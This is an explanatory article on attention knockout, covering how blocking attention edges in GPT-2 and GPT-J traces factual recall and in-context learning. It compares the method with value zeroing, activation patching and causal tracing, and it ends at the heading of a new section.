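# Tracing factual recall and in-context learning with attention knockout

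## How does information move between words inside a language model?

Attention knockout is a technique for finding out how a language model arrives at a prediction. The model takes in a text and gives every possible next word a probability. To do this, it passes information from one word of the text to another along thousands of internal links. A researcher blocks some of these links, runs the model again and measures how much worse the prediction gets.

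Two studies from 2023 made this kind of experiment influential. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gave the technique its present name, attention knockout, and used it to trace how a model recalls a fact. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) blocked links in a similar way to trace how a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Both studies used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. These models are small by current standards, but they are transformers, which are still the standard design for large language models.

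### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in both GPT-2 and GPT-J). It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that serves as the token's starting representation. The list has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

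These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in this version of GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer has two parts: an attention part, and a small feedforward network that the literature calls an MLP, for multilayer perceptron. Each part computes a vector for every token, and the model adds the result to what was already there. For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

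Here $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the old vector, $a_i^{\ell}$ the output of attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which acts on one vector at a time and changes nothing in the argument.)

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so its value at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route from one layer's output to later layers. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, which some components appear to do.

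After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position, that of the prompt's final token, by an output matrix to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Because the prediction depends on this single vector, an earlier word can influence the next token only if information about that word reaches the last position.

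### What an attention head does

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs the model sums. Each head has its own learned matrices. With them it computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that is reading, while the key and the value belong to a position that it might read from. To find out how strongly position $i$ should read from position $j$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of $j$ (a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way), scales the result by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$, and applies the softmax across all the candidates $j$:

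$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. Suppose a head can read from three positions, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the three value vectors, multiplies the sum by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of the reading position.

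The remaining term, $M_{ij}$, is the causal mask. It is zero when $j$ is the reading position or an earlier one, and minus infinity when $j$ is later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get zero weight, and the weights on the allowed positions sum to one. The mask is needed because a model trained to predict the next word could simply copy it if that word were visible. Attention knockout works by setting more entries of the mask to minus infinity.

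An attention edge is a link that carries information from one position to another in a given layer and head. Each head in each layer has one edge for every pair of positions the mask allows, so a five-token prompt has fifteen edges per head, counting the edge from each position to itself.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's work has two parts, neither of which determines the other. The queries and keys determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from there and in what form.

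### Why everything must cross an attention edge

The MLP does not move information between tokens. It transforms the vector at one position and adds the result back at the same position, using the same weights at every position. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after attention, so it can immediately use the information that attention has just brought in. GPT-J runs the two in parallel, so its MLP first receives that information one layer later. Layer normalisation and the output matrix also process each position separately. Attention is the only component of a transformer layer that takes input from other tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

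Without attention, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can at best reproduce the statistics of word pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding MLPs but no attention would not change this, since the model would still process each position separately.

Information about earlier tokens reaches the last position only through attention edges, so researchers can learn how it travels by blocking those edges. It can also travel indirectly. Attention may carry information from the first token to the second in one layer, then from the second to the last several layers later. Each step of such a relay needs a separate layer, because the heads in a layer read the vectors that the previous layer produced. If a researcher blocks only the edge from the first token to the last, a relay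 can still deliver the information. But every relay ends with an edge into the last position, so blocking all edges from earlier positions into the last one, in every layer, would leave the model to predict from its final token alone.

### Two prompts

Geva and colleagues illustrate factual recall with the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct next token is "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, the other words are the relation tokens, and "Apple" is the attribute. The last word, "by", gives almost no information on its own about what comes next, so the vector at that position has to acquire both the identity of the company and the fact that the sentence is about its owner.

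The causal mask lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject's last token, "Music", is therefore the first place where the model can have the full name. No information from "is owned by" can reach "Music", so the layers would produce exactly the same output there if the sentence went on "was founded in" instead. Either the model stores information at "Music" that could serve many different continuations, or it finds the owner at a later position. The architecture allows several ways to combine the subject and relation. Geva and colleagues observe that the two could in principle merge at different layers and positions, and that attention, the MLPs or both could then produce the attribute.

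The running example for in-context learning is a prompt that asks for the sentiment of a film review. Wang and colleagues use a template with "Review:" before each text and "Sentiment:" before each answer, and include one solved example for each possible answer. With short made-up reviews, the prompt might read: "Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive Review: Dull from start to finish. Sentiment: Negative Review: I would gladly see it again. Sentiment:". A model that has learned the task from the examples continues with "Positive".

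Each solved example is called a demonstration. "Positive" and "Negative" are its label words, and the colon just before a label word is a separator. The unsolved review at the end is the test input, and the last position is the colon that follows it. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can get information from the demonstrations only during this one pass, over attention edges.

Here too, the mask rules some things out. The label word "Positive" can read from the first review, but not from the second review or the test input. Only the tokens at the end can read from everything. But the model could still produce the same output in very different ways. The final colon might read the words of both demonstrations directly, or tokens in between might first collect what matters about each demonstration, leaving the final colon with only a few places to read from.

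### Reading a vector as words

Researchers can inspect a model's internal vectors by translating them into words. The output matrix works on any vector of the right length, and the residual stream has the same length at every layer. A researcher can therefore apply the output matrix to the vector at any position in an intermediate layer and get a ranking of the whole vocabulary. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, the ranking shows which token the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing.

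The method assumes that a direction which stands for "Apple" in the last layer also stands for "Apple" in earlier layers, but nothing in training enforces this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the projection fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because the way layers represent things drifts through the model. The problem is worst in the earliest layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) proposes a correction called the Jacobian lens. It uses a thousand prompts to estimate how a vector in a given layer affects the model's later output on average, converts the vector using that estimate, and then applies the output matrix. Its readings make sense in earlier layers than those of the plain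 projection, but they remain noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

When an early vector projects to gibberish, the projection method is probably a large part of the reason. A 2026 forum post, *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, changes how the Jacobian lens computes its averages and tries both versions on the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the modified lens shows "basketball" in layer 4, while the original doesn't show it until layer 20. Projection is therefore better evidence that a vector contains a fact than that it lacks one. An early vector that projects to gibberish may still contain the fact, and a word that first appears in layer 20 may have arrived earlier.

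Reading information from a vector is no evidence, by itself, that the model uses that information. The same post tests this separately, with 30 two-step questions such as "The capital of the country where sushi originated is". The test removed from the model's vectors the direction that the post's lens assigns to the unstated middle step (here "Japan") and counted how many correct answers the model lost. Unlike reading a vector, this changes the model's computation. On nearly all the models tested, the loss was larger than when the test removed the directions that the older lenses pick out.

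### Why attention weights are not enough

Researchers have largely stopped using attention weights to infer where information travels, although the weights are easy to read, with one number per edge. If "by" gives most of its weight to "Music" in some head, they generally wouldn't conclude from this alone that information about the company travels along that edge. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field generally regards raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of what a model does.

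Part of the reason is that an attention weight gives the proportion in which a head takes up a value vector, but doesn't reflect the vector's length. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 1, which is more than twelve times as long. Ferrando and colleagues describe measures that account for vector length by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to.

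A second problem is that the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one even when there is no useful information to move, so a head that does nothing useful on a given prompt still has large weights somewhere, often on the first token. Studies that Ferrando and colleagues cite found that removing even a large fraction of a model's heads may do little harm to its performance, although the weights of those heads also summed to one.

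Later layers may cancel what a head has written or leave it unused, or the same information may also reach the last position by another route. Neither the weight on an edge nor the size of the vectors can reveal these effects, because both are set before the effects occur.

To test whether a prediction depends on something inside the model, researchers have to change that thing and see whether the prediction changes too. In the general scheme set out by Ferrando and colleagues, they treat the model as a causal graph, replace the value that a component computes, run the rest of the model from there, and compare the new output with the original. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another prompt, while other experiments use an average over many prompts, zeros, or random noise. Zeros and noise can push the model into states that it never enters in normal use, and the prediction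 may then change sharply for reasons that have little to do with the component being studied. All these replacements change the value held at a position. Attention knockout instead blocks other positions from reading that value, without directly changing it, which makes it a more natural tool for tracing where information travels.

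## How does attention knockout work?

Most later attention knockout studies use Geva and colleagues' procedure but vary the positions, the layers or how they measure the damage.

### Blocking an edge

An edge connects a target, the position that attends, to a source, the position it attends to. Geva and colleagues swap these two terms. In their main experiment, the target is always the last position. For "Beats Music is owned by", they block "by" from attending to the subject "Beats Music" in one set of runs, to "is owned" in another, and to itself in a third.

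The block is an edit to the causal mask. Let $T$ be the set of targets, $S$ the set of sources and $W$ the set of layers. Before the softmax, the researcher sets

$$M_{ij}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } i \in T,\; j \in S,\; \ell \in W \text{ and every head } h$$

and leaves all other entries alone. The attention weight on each blocked edge is then exactly zero, so nothing from the source's value vector reaches the target over that edge. *Back to the Question* (2026), which applies the same edit to a model that reads images, describes all other attention connections as unchanged. That is true of the mask but not of the weights. The softmax still makes each head's weights sum to one, so it spreads the blocked weight over the edges that remain, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. At least one edge has to stay open, because the softmax would otherwise divide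 zero by zero.

Blocking attention edges into the last position changes only that position's vectors, because no other position can attend to it. A block in the middle of the prompt also affects later positions. When Wang and colleagues stop label words from attending to the text before them, they also change the information that later positions get from those label words.

Information from the blocked words can also still reach the final token through other tokens, so *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) treats knocking out the final token's attention edges as a measure of how much it reads directly from those words, not of its total access to them.

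Researchers usually block all heads of a layer together because several heads may carry the same information. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives an example of how widely information can be spread across heads. Khan and colleagues studied Laya, a small model that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya reads the option's score at a marker token placed in front of it. When they moved each name to another option's description, one version of the model picked the option with the right name and the wrong description on 67% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from the markers to the name tokens in all heads of four layers cut this to 16%. Replacing a single head's output with its average never changed the rate by more than 9 percentage points.

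### Why a window of layers?

Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect. The vector at "Music" keeps most of its content from one layer to the next, so information blocked from reaching "by" in layer 20 may reach it in layer 21. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, blocks several neighbouring layers at once to prevent this kind of bypass. Geva and colleagues use a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model. In GPT-2, the window centred on layer 20 covers layers 16 to 24. They centre the window on each layer in turn and measure the effect. For three groups of sources in GPT-2, this takes more than 140 altered runs per prompt.

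The windows overlap, so the curve is less precise than it looks with one point per layer. If "by" took information from the subject in only one layer, the curve would dip at all nine windows containing that layer. Papers also differ in where they plot a window. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to a family of language models called Mamba, plots each window at its first layer. The same dip therefore appears four layers earlier than it would in the plots of Geva and colleagues.

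Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers to check that their results did not depend on the width. The overall pattern stayed the same, and the drops grew as the window widened. The exception was GPT-2 with a one-layer window, where blocking the relation tokens made no significant difference. They suggest that the model processes information about the relation over several layers, in which case the other layers could still process it when one is blocked.

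A wide window has drawbacks too, because it locates the reading less precisely and disturbs the model more. Endy and colleagues also use nine layers, which is 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models they tested, and knockout hurt those models far more than the larger ones. They recommend narrower windows for smaller models. *VLA-Trace* also blocks some edges in every layer at once, which tests whether the model needs a direct route at all but doesn't show at what depth the model uses it.

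### Measuring the damage

Geva and colleagues record the probability of the attribute in the normal run, $p$, and in the blocked run, $p'$, and report the relative change:

$$\Delta = \frac{p' - p}{p} \times 100\%$$

For example, if blocking the subject lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.40 to 0.30, the relative change is −25%. A plot shows this change at each layer, with a separate curve for each group of sources. A deep dip means the prediction depends on the edges in that window. If the attribute has several tokens, only the probability of the first is measured, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

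They use prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts, and keep only those the model answers correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J). If the model doesn't produce the right answer, there is no successful recall to trace. The relative change also becomes erratic when the starting probability is tiny, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 would count as +100%. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, also states that the reliability of knockout depends on high accuracy in the normal run. Endy and colleagues go further and use only the 672 prompts that all their models answer correctly, so that differences between models cannot come from differences between prompts. They got similar results when they gave each model its own set of correct prompts. Because of this filter, the curves describe successful recall and may not apply to a model's mistakes.

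Some studies instead measure the change in the answer's log probability. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides this change by the size of the original log probability, and warns that the same absolute change then looks larger in a more confident model. For example, suppose a knockout halves the answer's probability, from 0.9 to 0.45 in one model and from 0.3 to 0.15 in another. The relative change in probability is −50% in both, but the relative change in log probability is about −658% in the first model and −58% in the second.

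Wang and colleagues compare the model's outputs with and without the block instead of using the answer's probability. Their "label loyalty" measures how consistently the model gives the same label in both runs. Their "word loyalty" takes the five most probable words from each run and divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number of distinct words across the two lists. If the lists share three words, the result is 3/7, or about 0.43. Because both measures use the model's normal output as the reference, they make sense even where that output is wrong, but you can't tell from a low score whether the block made the model worse.

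A drop could also come from disturbing the model in general, so careful studies block comparable edges that should not matter. *Cultural Binding Heads*, which traces how models connect a cultural item with an identity, blocks the edges between the item and an unrelated identity as a control. Wang and colleagues isolate random words that are not labels. Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' edges to the question, the other options and the text, and found no effect on how often Laya followed the name.

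### One head, worked by hand

The details of the block matter, and a single head is enough to show why. Suppose the head reads into the last position with weights of 0.40 on the first position, 0.30 on the subject, 0.20 on the relation tokens and 0.10 on the last position itself. What each of these contributes to the answer depends on how far its value vector points in the direction that raises the score of "Apple". Let these amounts be 0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The head's output in that direction is then

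$$0.40 \times 0 + 0.30 \times 2.0 + 0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.72$$

and 0.60 of it comes from the subject. Researchers have several ways to remove or alter that contribution:

| Change to the subject's edge | Weights (first, subject, relation, last) | Output towards "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Mask it before the softmax | 0.57, 0, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.17 |
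| Set its weight to zero after the softmax | 0.40, 0, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Set its value vector to zero | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Substitute a typical subject's value of 1.5 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.57 |

Masking leaves 0.17 rather than 0.12 because the other weights grow. The three remaining weights sum to 0.70, and the softmax divides each of them by 0.70 to bring the total back to one. More generally, if the head's output is $o$ and the researcher masks a position with weight $w$ and value $v$, the output falls by

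$$\frac{w\,(v - o)}{1 - w}$$

For the subject this is $0.30 \times (2.0 - 0.72) / 0.70$, or about 0.55. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) derive a formula of the same form to estimate how much a word's score would fall if one head could not read parts of an image. With the formula, they don't need a separate run for every head and every word, in a model that may have over a thousand heads. Across six models, the median rank correlation between their estimates and the effects of real knockouts was at least 0.999.

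The formula implies that masking a position lowers the head's output only if that position's value is higher than the output. In the example, the relation tokens contribute 0.10 towards "Apple", but their value of 0.5 is below the output of 0.72. Masking them raises the output to about 0.78, because the subject receives most of the freed weight that doesn't go to the first position. Setting their weight to zero after the softmax instead lowers the output to 0.62. So a rise after masking doesn't prove that the blocked tokens made a negative contribution to the answer.

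### Removing a weight or a value

Masking shows what the head does when it has to read from somewhere else. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax removes only the source's own contribution. Wang and colleagues describe their block as setting entries of the attention matrix to zero. The two methods can give very different results when the block covers nearly everything. Suppose a label word's attention weight on itself is 0.10 and the block cuts it off from all earlier words. Zeroing leaves the head with a tenth of the label word's own value, while masking raises that weight to one.

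Endy and colleagues also set the entry for a pair of tokens to zero. Mamba has no softmax at this point, so nothing redistributes the removed amount. They follow Geva and colleagues for GPT-2, so some of the difference they find between the two models could come from how the knockout is done.

For a single edge, setting the value vector to zero gives the same output as setting the attention weight to zero. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. They leave all queries and keys intact, because removing a token's vector altogether would change the attention pattern they want to study. Their measurement is more local than a knockout. For each pair of tokens in each layer, they calculate the cosine distance between one token's output vector before and after the other's value is set to zero. This shows how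 much one token affects another's vector in that layer, but not whether the final prediction depends on that effect.

They tested value zeroing on BERT and two similar models, using sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, as "pictures" determines "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". It identified the decisive word better than the other methods they compared, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used value zeroing to trace which of several cues in a text shapes the vector of a target word.

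Geva and colleagues say value zeroing has the same blocking effect as their knockout. Both stop the source's value from arriving, but they leave the other attention weights different, which can matter in a real model. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared the two in a model that controls a robot, using the token at the start of its input. Masking that token disturbed the attention output 1.91 times as much on average as zeroing its value, yet changed the robot's planned movements less in all 15 starting situations tested. The size of a disturbance inside one layer is evidently a poor guide to its final effect. Over 250 trials, zeroing the value raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points (6.0 in a second run), while masking raised it by 3.6 points, which could be chance.

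### Replacing what an edge carries

In the worked example, substituting a typical subject's value lowers the output only from 0.72 to 0.57. The subject contributed 0.60, but a typical subject would have contributed 0.45, so only 0.15 is particular to Beats Music. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for whole heads. Setting a head's output to zero removes both its average and its response to the particular input, while substituting the average removes only the response. Knocking out an edge may therefore have an effect mainly because it removes the information that the prompt names some company. To find out whether the output depends on which company the prompt names, a researcher has to replace the information rather than remove it.

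In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) test attention edges in prompts with demonstrations. They also run the model on a second prompt, which keeps the separators but replaces the inputs and answers with random words. At a chosen edge, they replace the source's keys and values with those from the second run, in all layers and heads, while other positions still use the originals. Because both prompts follow the same template, a drop in performance means that the edge carried information about the words themselves. They point out that zeroing an edge cannot show this, since the edge might carry only the information that a template is present.

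Replacing the keys as well as the values changes where the head reads. In the worked example, suppose the typical subject's key also matches the query less well, halving the exponential of its score. The subject's weight then falls from 0.30 to about 0.18, and the output is about 0.41 instead of 0.57. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separates the two effects by replacing only the keys or only the values at the label words. Replacing keys tests whether a label word's information affects how strongly heads read from it, and replacing values tests whether it affects what information they read.

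Replacement can also do harm by putting wrong information into the model. Zheng and colleagues found that masking or zeroing the first and last tokens of the robot's planned movement sequence made no clear difference to its success rate. Replacing those tokens' values with ones from another situation lowered the rate by 3.2 to 7.2 points, although only the largest drop was clearly more than chance. Harm from replacement is therefore weaker evidence than harm from masking or zeroing that the model needed the original information.

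### Restoring instead of blocking

A year before Geva and colleagues, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had traced facts through the same GPT-2 model by a different method, causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching and takes three runs. On the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the first run is normal and the researcher saves every internal vector. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors, and the model will usually no longer predict "Seattle". The third run has the same noise, but the researcher puts one saved vector back at one position in one layer and lets the model continue from there. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that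 vector:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points.

Causal tracing finds vectors that are sufficient to restore the answer, while knockout finds edges that are necessary for it, so the two methods can give different results. If the subject's identity can reach the last position by either of two routes, blocking one may do no damage, yet restoring a vector on either would recover the answer. The opposite can happen with the relation. Meng and colleagues add noise only to the subject, so information about the relation is still intact in the corrupted run. Restoring a vector that holds only that information changes nothing, even if blocking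 the edges that carry it would ruin the prediction.

Khan and colleagues used both approaches on Laya, with swapped names in place of noise. Their knockout experiments had indicated that information moves from the names to the markers mainly in layers 14 to 17 of 28. When they copied the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into the run with swapped names, the model recovered from layer 16 onwards. Restoring the vectors of the descriptions, the question or the text had no effect. This is consistent with the knockout result, because by layer 16 the markers' vectors already contain much of the information they get from the names.

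## When do the subject and the relation reach the last position?

In GPT-2 and GPT-J, information from the relation tokens reaches the last position in earlier layers than information from the subject. Geva and colleagues found this order in 2023 by blocking the last position's attention to each group of tokens in turn. In "Beats Music is owned by", the last token, "by", depends on "is owned" in the earlier layers and on "Beats Music" in the middle and upper layers. The architecture doesn't impose this order, since "by" can attend to every earlier token in every layer.

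### The two drops

The experiment collected prompts using a procedure from Meng and colleagues. They let GPT-2 continue sentence openings from CounterFact with its most probable words, and kept the texts in which the correct answer came before any other capitalised word. Each prompt is the text up to that answer, for example "Siemiatycze is located in the country of" or "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is". Although GPT-2 answered these prompts correctly, Meng and colleagues found that it gave the correct word an average probability of only 27.0% in a sample of 1,000.

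In each model, Geva and colleagues saw two separate dips in the answer's probability. Blocking attention to the relation tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered it by up to 60%.

A 60% fall from a probability of 27% would leave about 11%. The noise that Meng and colleagues added to the subject's starting vectors left 8.5%. Blocking the last position's direct attention to the subject in nine of GPT-2's 48 layers therefore causes much of the drop that corrupting the subject from the outset causes, although the largest fall is only 40% if attention to the prompt's first token is not blocked.

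Endy and colleagues later repeated the experiment on GPT-2 models with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In all three, blocking the relation tokens did the most harm in the very early layers and gradually less in later layers, while blocking the subject tokens did the most harm in what they call the late-intermediate layers.

Two other methods place the subject's arrival at a similar depth. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, then restored the original attention outputs at the last position in ten consecutive layers. The answer's average probability rose most, from 8.5% to 16.5%, when those layers were centred on layer 32 of 48. Since only the subject had been corrupted, the recovery must come from information about the subject that attention delivers around that depth.

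Geva and colleagues also used a method that doesn't block attention. For each token's vector in each layer, they computed the gradient, which is the rate at which the predicted word's score changes as the vector changes, and multiplied it by the vector. The size of the product is a rough estimate of how much the prediction still depends on that vector. On average, the relation tokens mattered only in the first few layers, and the subject tokens mattered until about two thirds of the way through the model. Because this estimate comes from the unmodified model, the order can't simply be a side effect of masking.

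### Does word order explain the timing?

Distance from the last position does not seem to explain why the subject is read later than the relation in prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", where the relation is closer to the end. Geva and colleagues split the prompts into those that begin with the subject and those in which it comes later, such as "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is". If distance set the timing, the subject would be read earlier in the second group, but the dip from blocking attention to the subject covered the same range of layers in both.

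The relation's dip did change when the relation came first. Blocking the relation did more damage, and the damage spread across all the layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first token of the prompt, which belongs to the relation in these sentences and which GPT-like models depend on regardless of what word it is. When they reran the main experiment without blocking the first token, the two dips were shallower but still fell in different layers. The word-order check alone is therefore strong evidence about the subject's timing but weaker evidence about the relation's.

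### Which subject token matters?

Geva and colleagues tested in GPT-2 whether the last position depends on the subject's last token, the only one that can hold the full name. They blocked the last position from reading all but one of the subject's tokens, and varied which one it could read. The model usually kept its prediction when the last position could read only the subject's last token, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when it could read only the first token or only the second-to-last.

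These falls can exceed the 60% from blocking the entire subject, even though fewer edges are blocked. This may be because the softmax reassigns attention to the tokens that remain. If "Music" is masked and "Beats" is not, heads that would have attended to the full name may attend more strongly to "Beats", which could push the prediction towards a wrong answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which token matters than of how much it matters.

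The last subject token usually matters most, but there are exceptions. Using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token for the maker of Windows Media Player was "Windows", and that the information also seemed to pass through attention at "Media". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame". In these names, an early word already narrows down the answer.

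In another of their examples, GPT-2 had to complete a prompt with a musician's instrument, and no part of the musician's name was decisive. The model seemed to predict "piano" mainly from the word "performing" in the prompt. A sample of correct answers can include some that are correct by chance, like this one, and blocking attention to the subject would probably affect them little. The averages over 1,200 prompts may therefore combine answers that depend heavily on the subject with some that hardly do.

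### Why does blocking one layer do nothing to the relation?

Blocking attention to the relation lowered the prediction probability at earlier layers than blocking attention to the subject did. This held at every window width except a single-layer window in GPT-2, which Geva and colleagues attribute to the model processing the relation over several layers.

The arithmetic makes that plausible. If blocking a nine-layer window cuts the probability by 40%, and each layer contributes the same proportional loss, then blocking one layer would cut it by about 5.5%, which is easy to miss among prompts that vary a great deal. Overlap between layers would make the effect smaller still. But the result counts against a strict chain of steps in which one layer must read something from the relation tokens that no other layer can supply, because blocking that layer alone would break the chain.

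GPT-J didn't show the exception. It has only 28 layers, so each may have to do a larger share of the reading. Meng and colleagues similarly suggest that, because GPT-J has fewer layers, attention may have to process a subject's name in just one or two of them. In GPT-2, by contrast, they found that restoring the output of a single attention part or MLP generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten layers at a time.

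A rival explanation is that the rest of the model compensates for the blocked layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla, a seven-billion-parameter model, also with CounterFact prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more than usual to the predicted word's score. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

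Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that nothing switches on when a component is removed. In four models judging whether statements were true or false, they gradually weakened the main signal for the verdict. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to how much of the signal was removed. Fifty-two of these were what they call counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens.

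This kind of compensation explains the exception less well than reading over several layers does. McGrath and colleagues found compensation mainly in the middle and later layers, whereas the relation's dip is early. And if compensation is proportional, as Ahmad and colleagues found, it should shrink the effects of narrow and wide windows by about the same fraction, not make one vanish while the other stays at 35 to 45%. Compensation could still make all the drops understate how much the undisturbed model relies on the blocked edges.

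### What travels along these edges?

The knockout experiment shows which edges the prediction depends on and in what order, but not what information they carry. Endy and colleagues state the same limitation for their own experiments. We can't assume that edges from the relation tokens carry the relation and edges from the subject carry the subject, because the tokens have been exchanging information since the first layer. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the vector at "owned" can already include something about the company.

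*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) tested for such mixing by blocking attention to the subject from every relation token except the last. The correct attribute then ranked lower among the words that certain heads promote when they attend to the relation tokens, so some information about the subject had evidently reached the last position through those tokens. When the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is", the causal mask instead allows the subject's last token to take in information about the relation.

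The last position still receives the relation after the early dip. *InversionView* (2024) examined 25 heads in the upper half of GPT-2 that often contribute strongly at the last position. It trained a second model to write texts that would give a head nearly the same output. What those texts have in common indicates what the output contains. For one head, the texts named many different subjects but all contained "developed by", so the head's output carried the relation.

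Six of the 25 heads carried almost only the relation, and five carried almost only information about the subject. The other heads varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes carried both. The six relation heads were in layers 24 to 33 and the five subject heads in layers 29 to 37, counting from zero. The relation therefore starts to arrive before the subject, as in the knockout experiment, but the two ranges overlap from layer 29 to layer 33. The last position has probably taken in most of the relation by those layers, so blocking further copies has little effect. A shallow part of the knockout curve is therefore weak evidence that no information is moving there.

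More recent experiments broadly support the order. *Beyond Importance* (2026) replaced a component's output in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with its output from another prompt and measured how much the predictions varied. For the attention part of layer 9, this variation fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the two prompts had the same subject but hardly changed when they had the same relation, so attention in this late layer responds mainly to the subject. At the last token, the MLP in the first layer responded to the relation. Some of this early signal may not need an attention edge, because prompts such as "X is a citizen of" and "X performs" end in different words.

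*Relation Before Entity* (2026) directly measured when information at the final token starts to control the output, and found that the relation does so in the middle layers and the specific answer only in the late ones. This is compatible with an earlier dip for the relation, since information can be present for several layers before it affects the output. The paper also notes that Geva and colleagues never measured how many layers separate the two stages in different architectures. The gap is less clear in *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a multilingual study that used the same knockout, where the subject and the relation both reached the end of the prompt in layers 10 to 20.

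Even so, the 2023 result has become part of what *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the canonical picture of factual recall, in which information about the subject collects at the subject's last token and attention passes the relation on to later positions.

The order alone doesn't explain why the subject comes second. The last position may need the relation before it can read the right attribute from "Music". Or the vector at "Music" may take many layers to build up its attributes, in which case the subject would arrive late regardless of what the last position already held.

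## What does the subject's last token hold when it is read?

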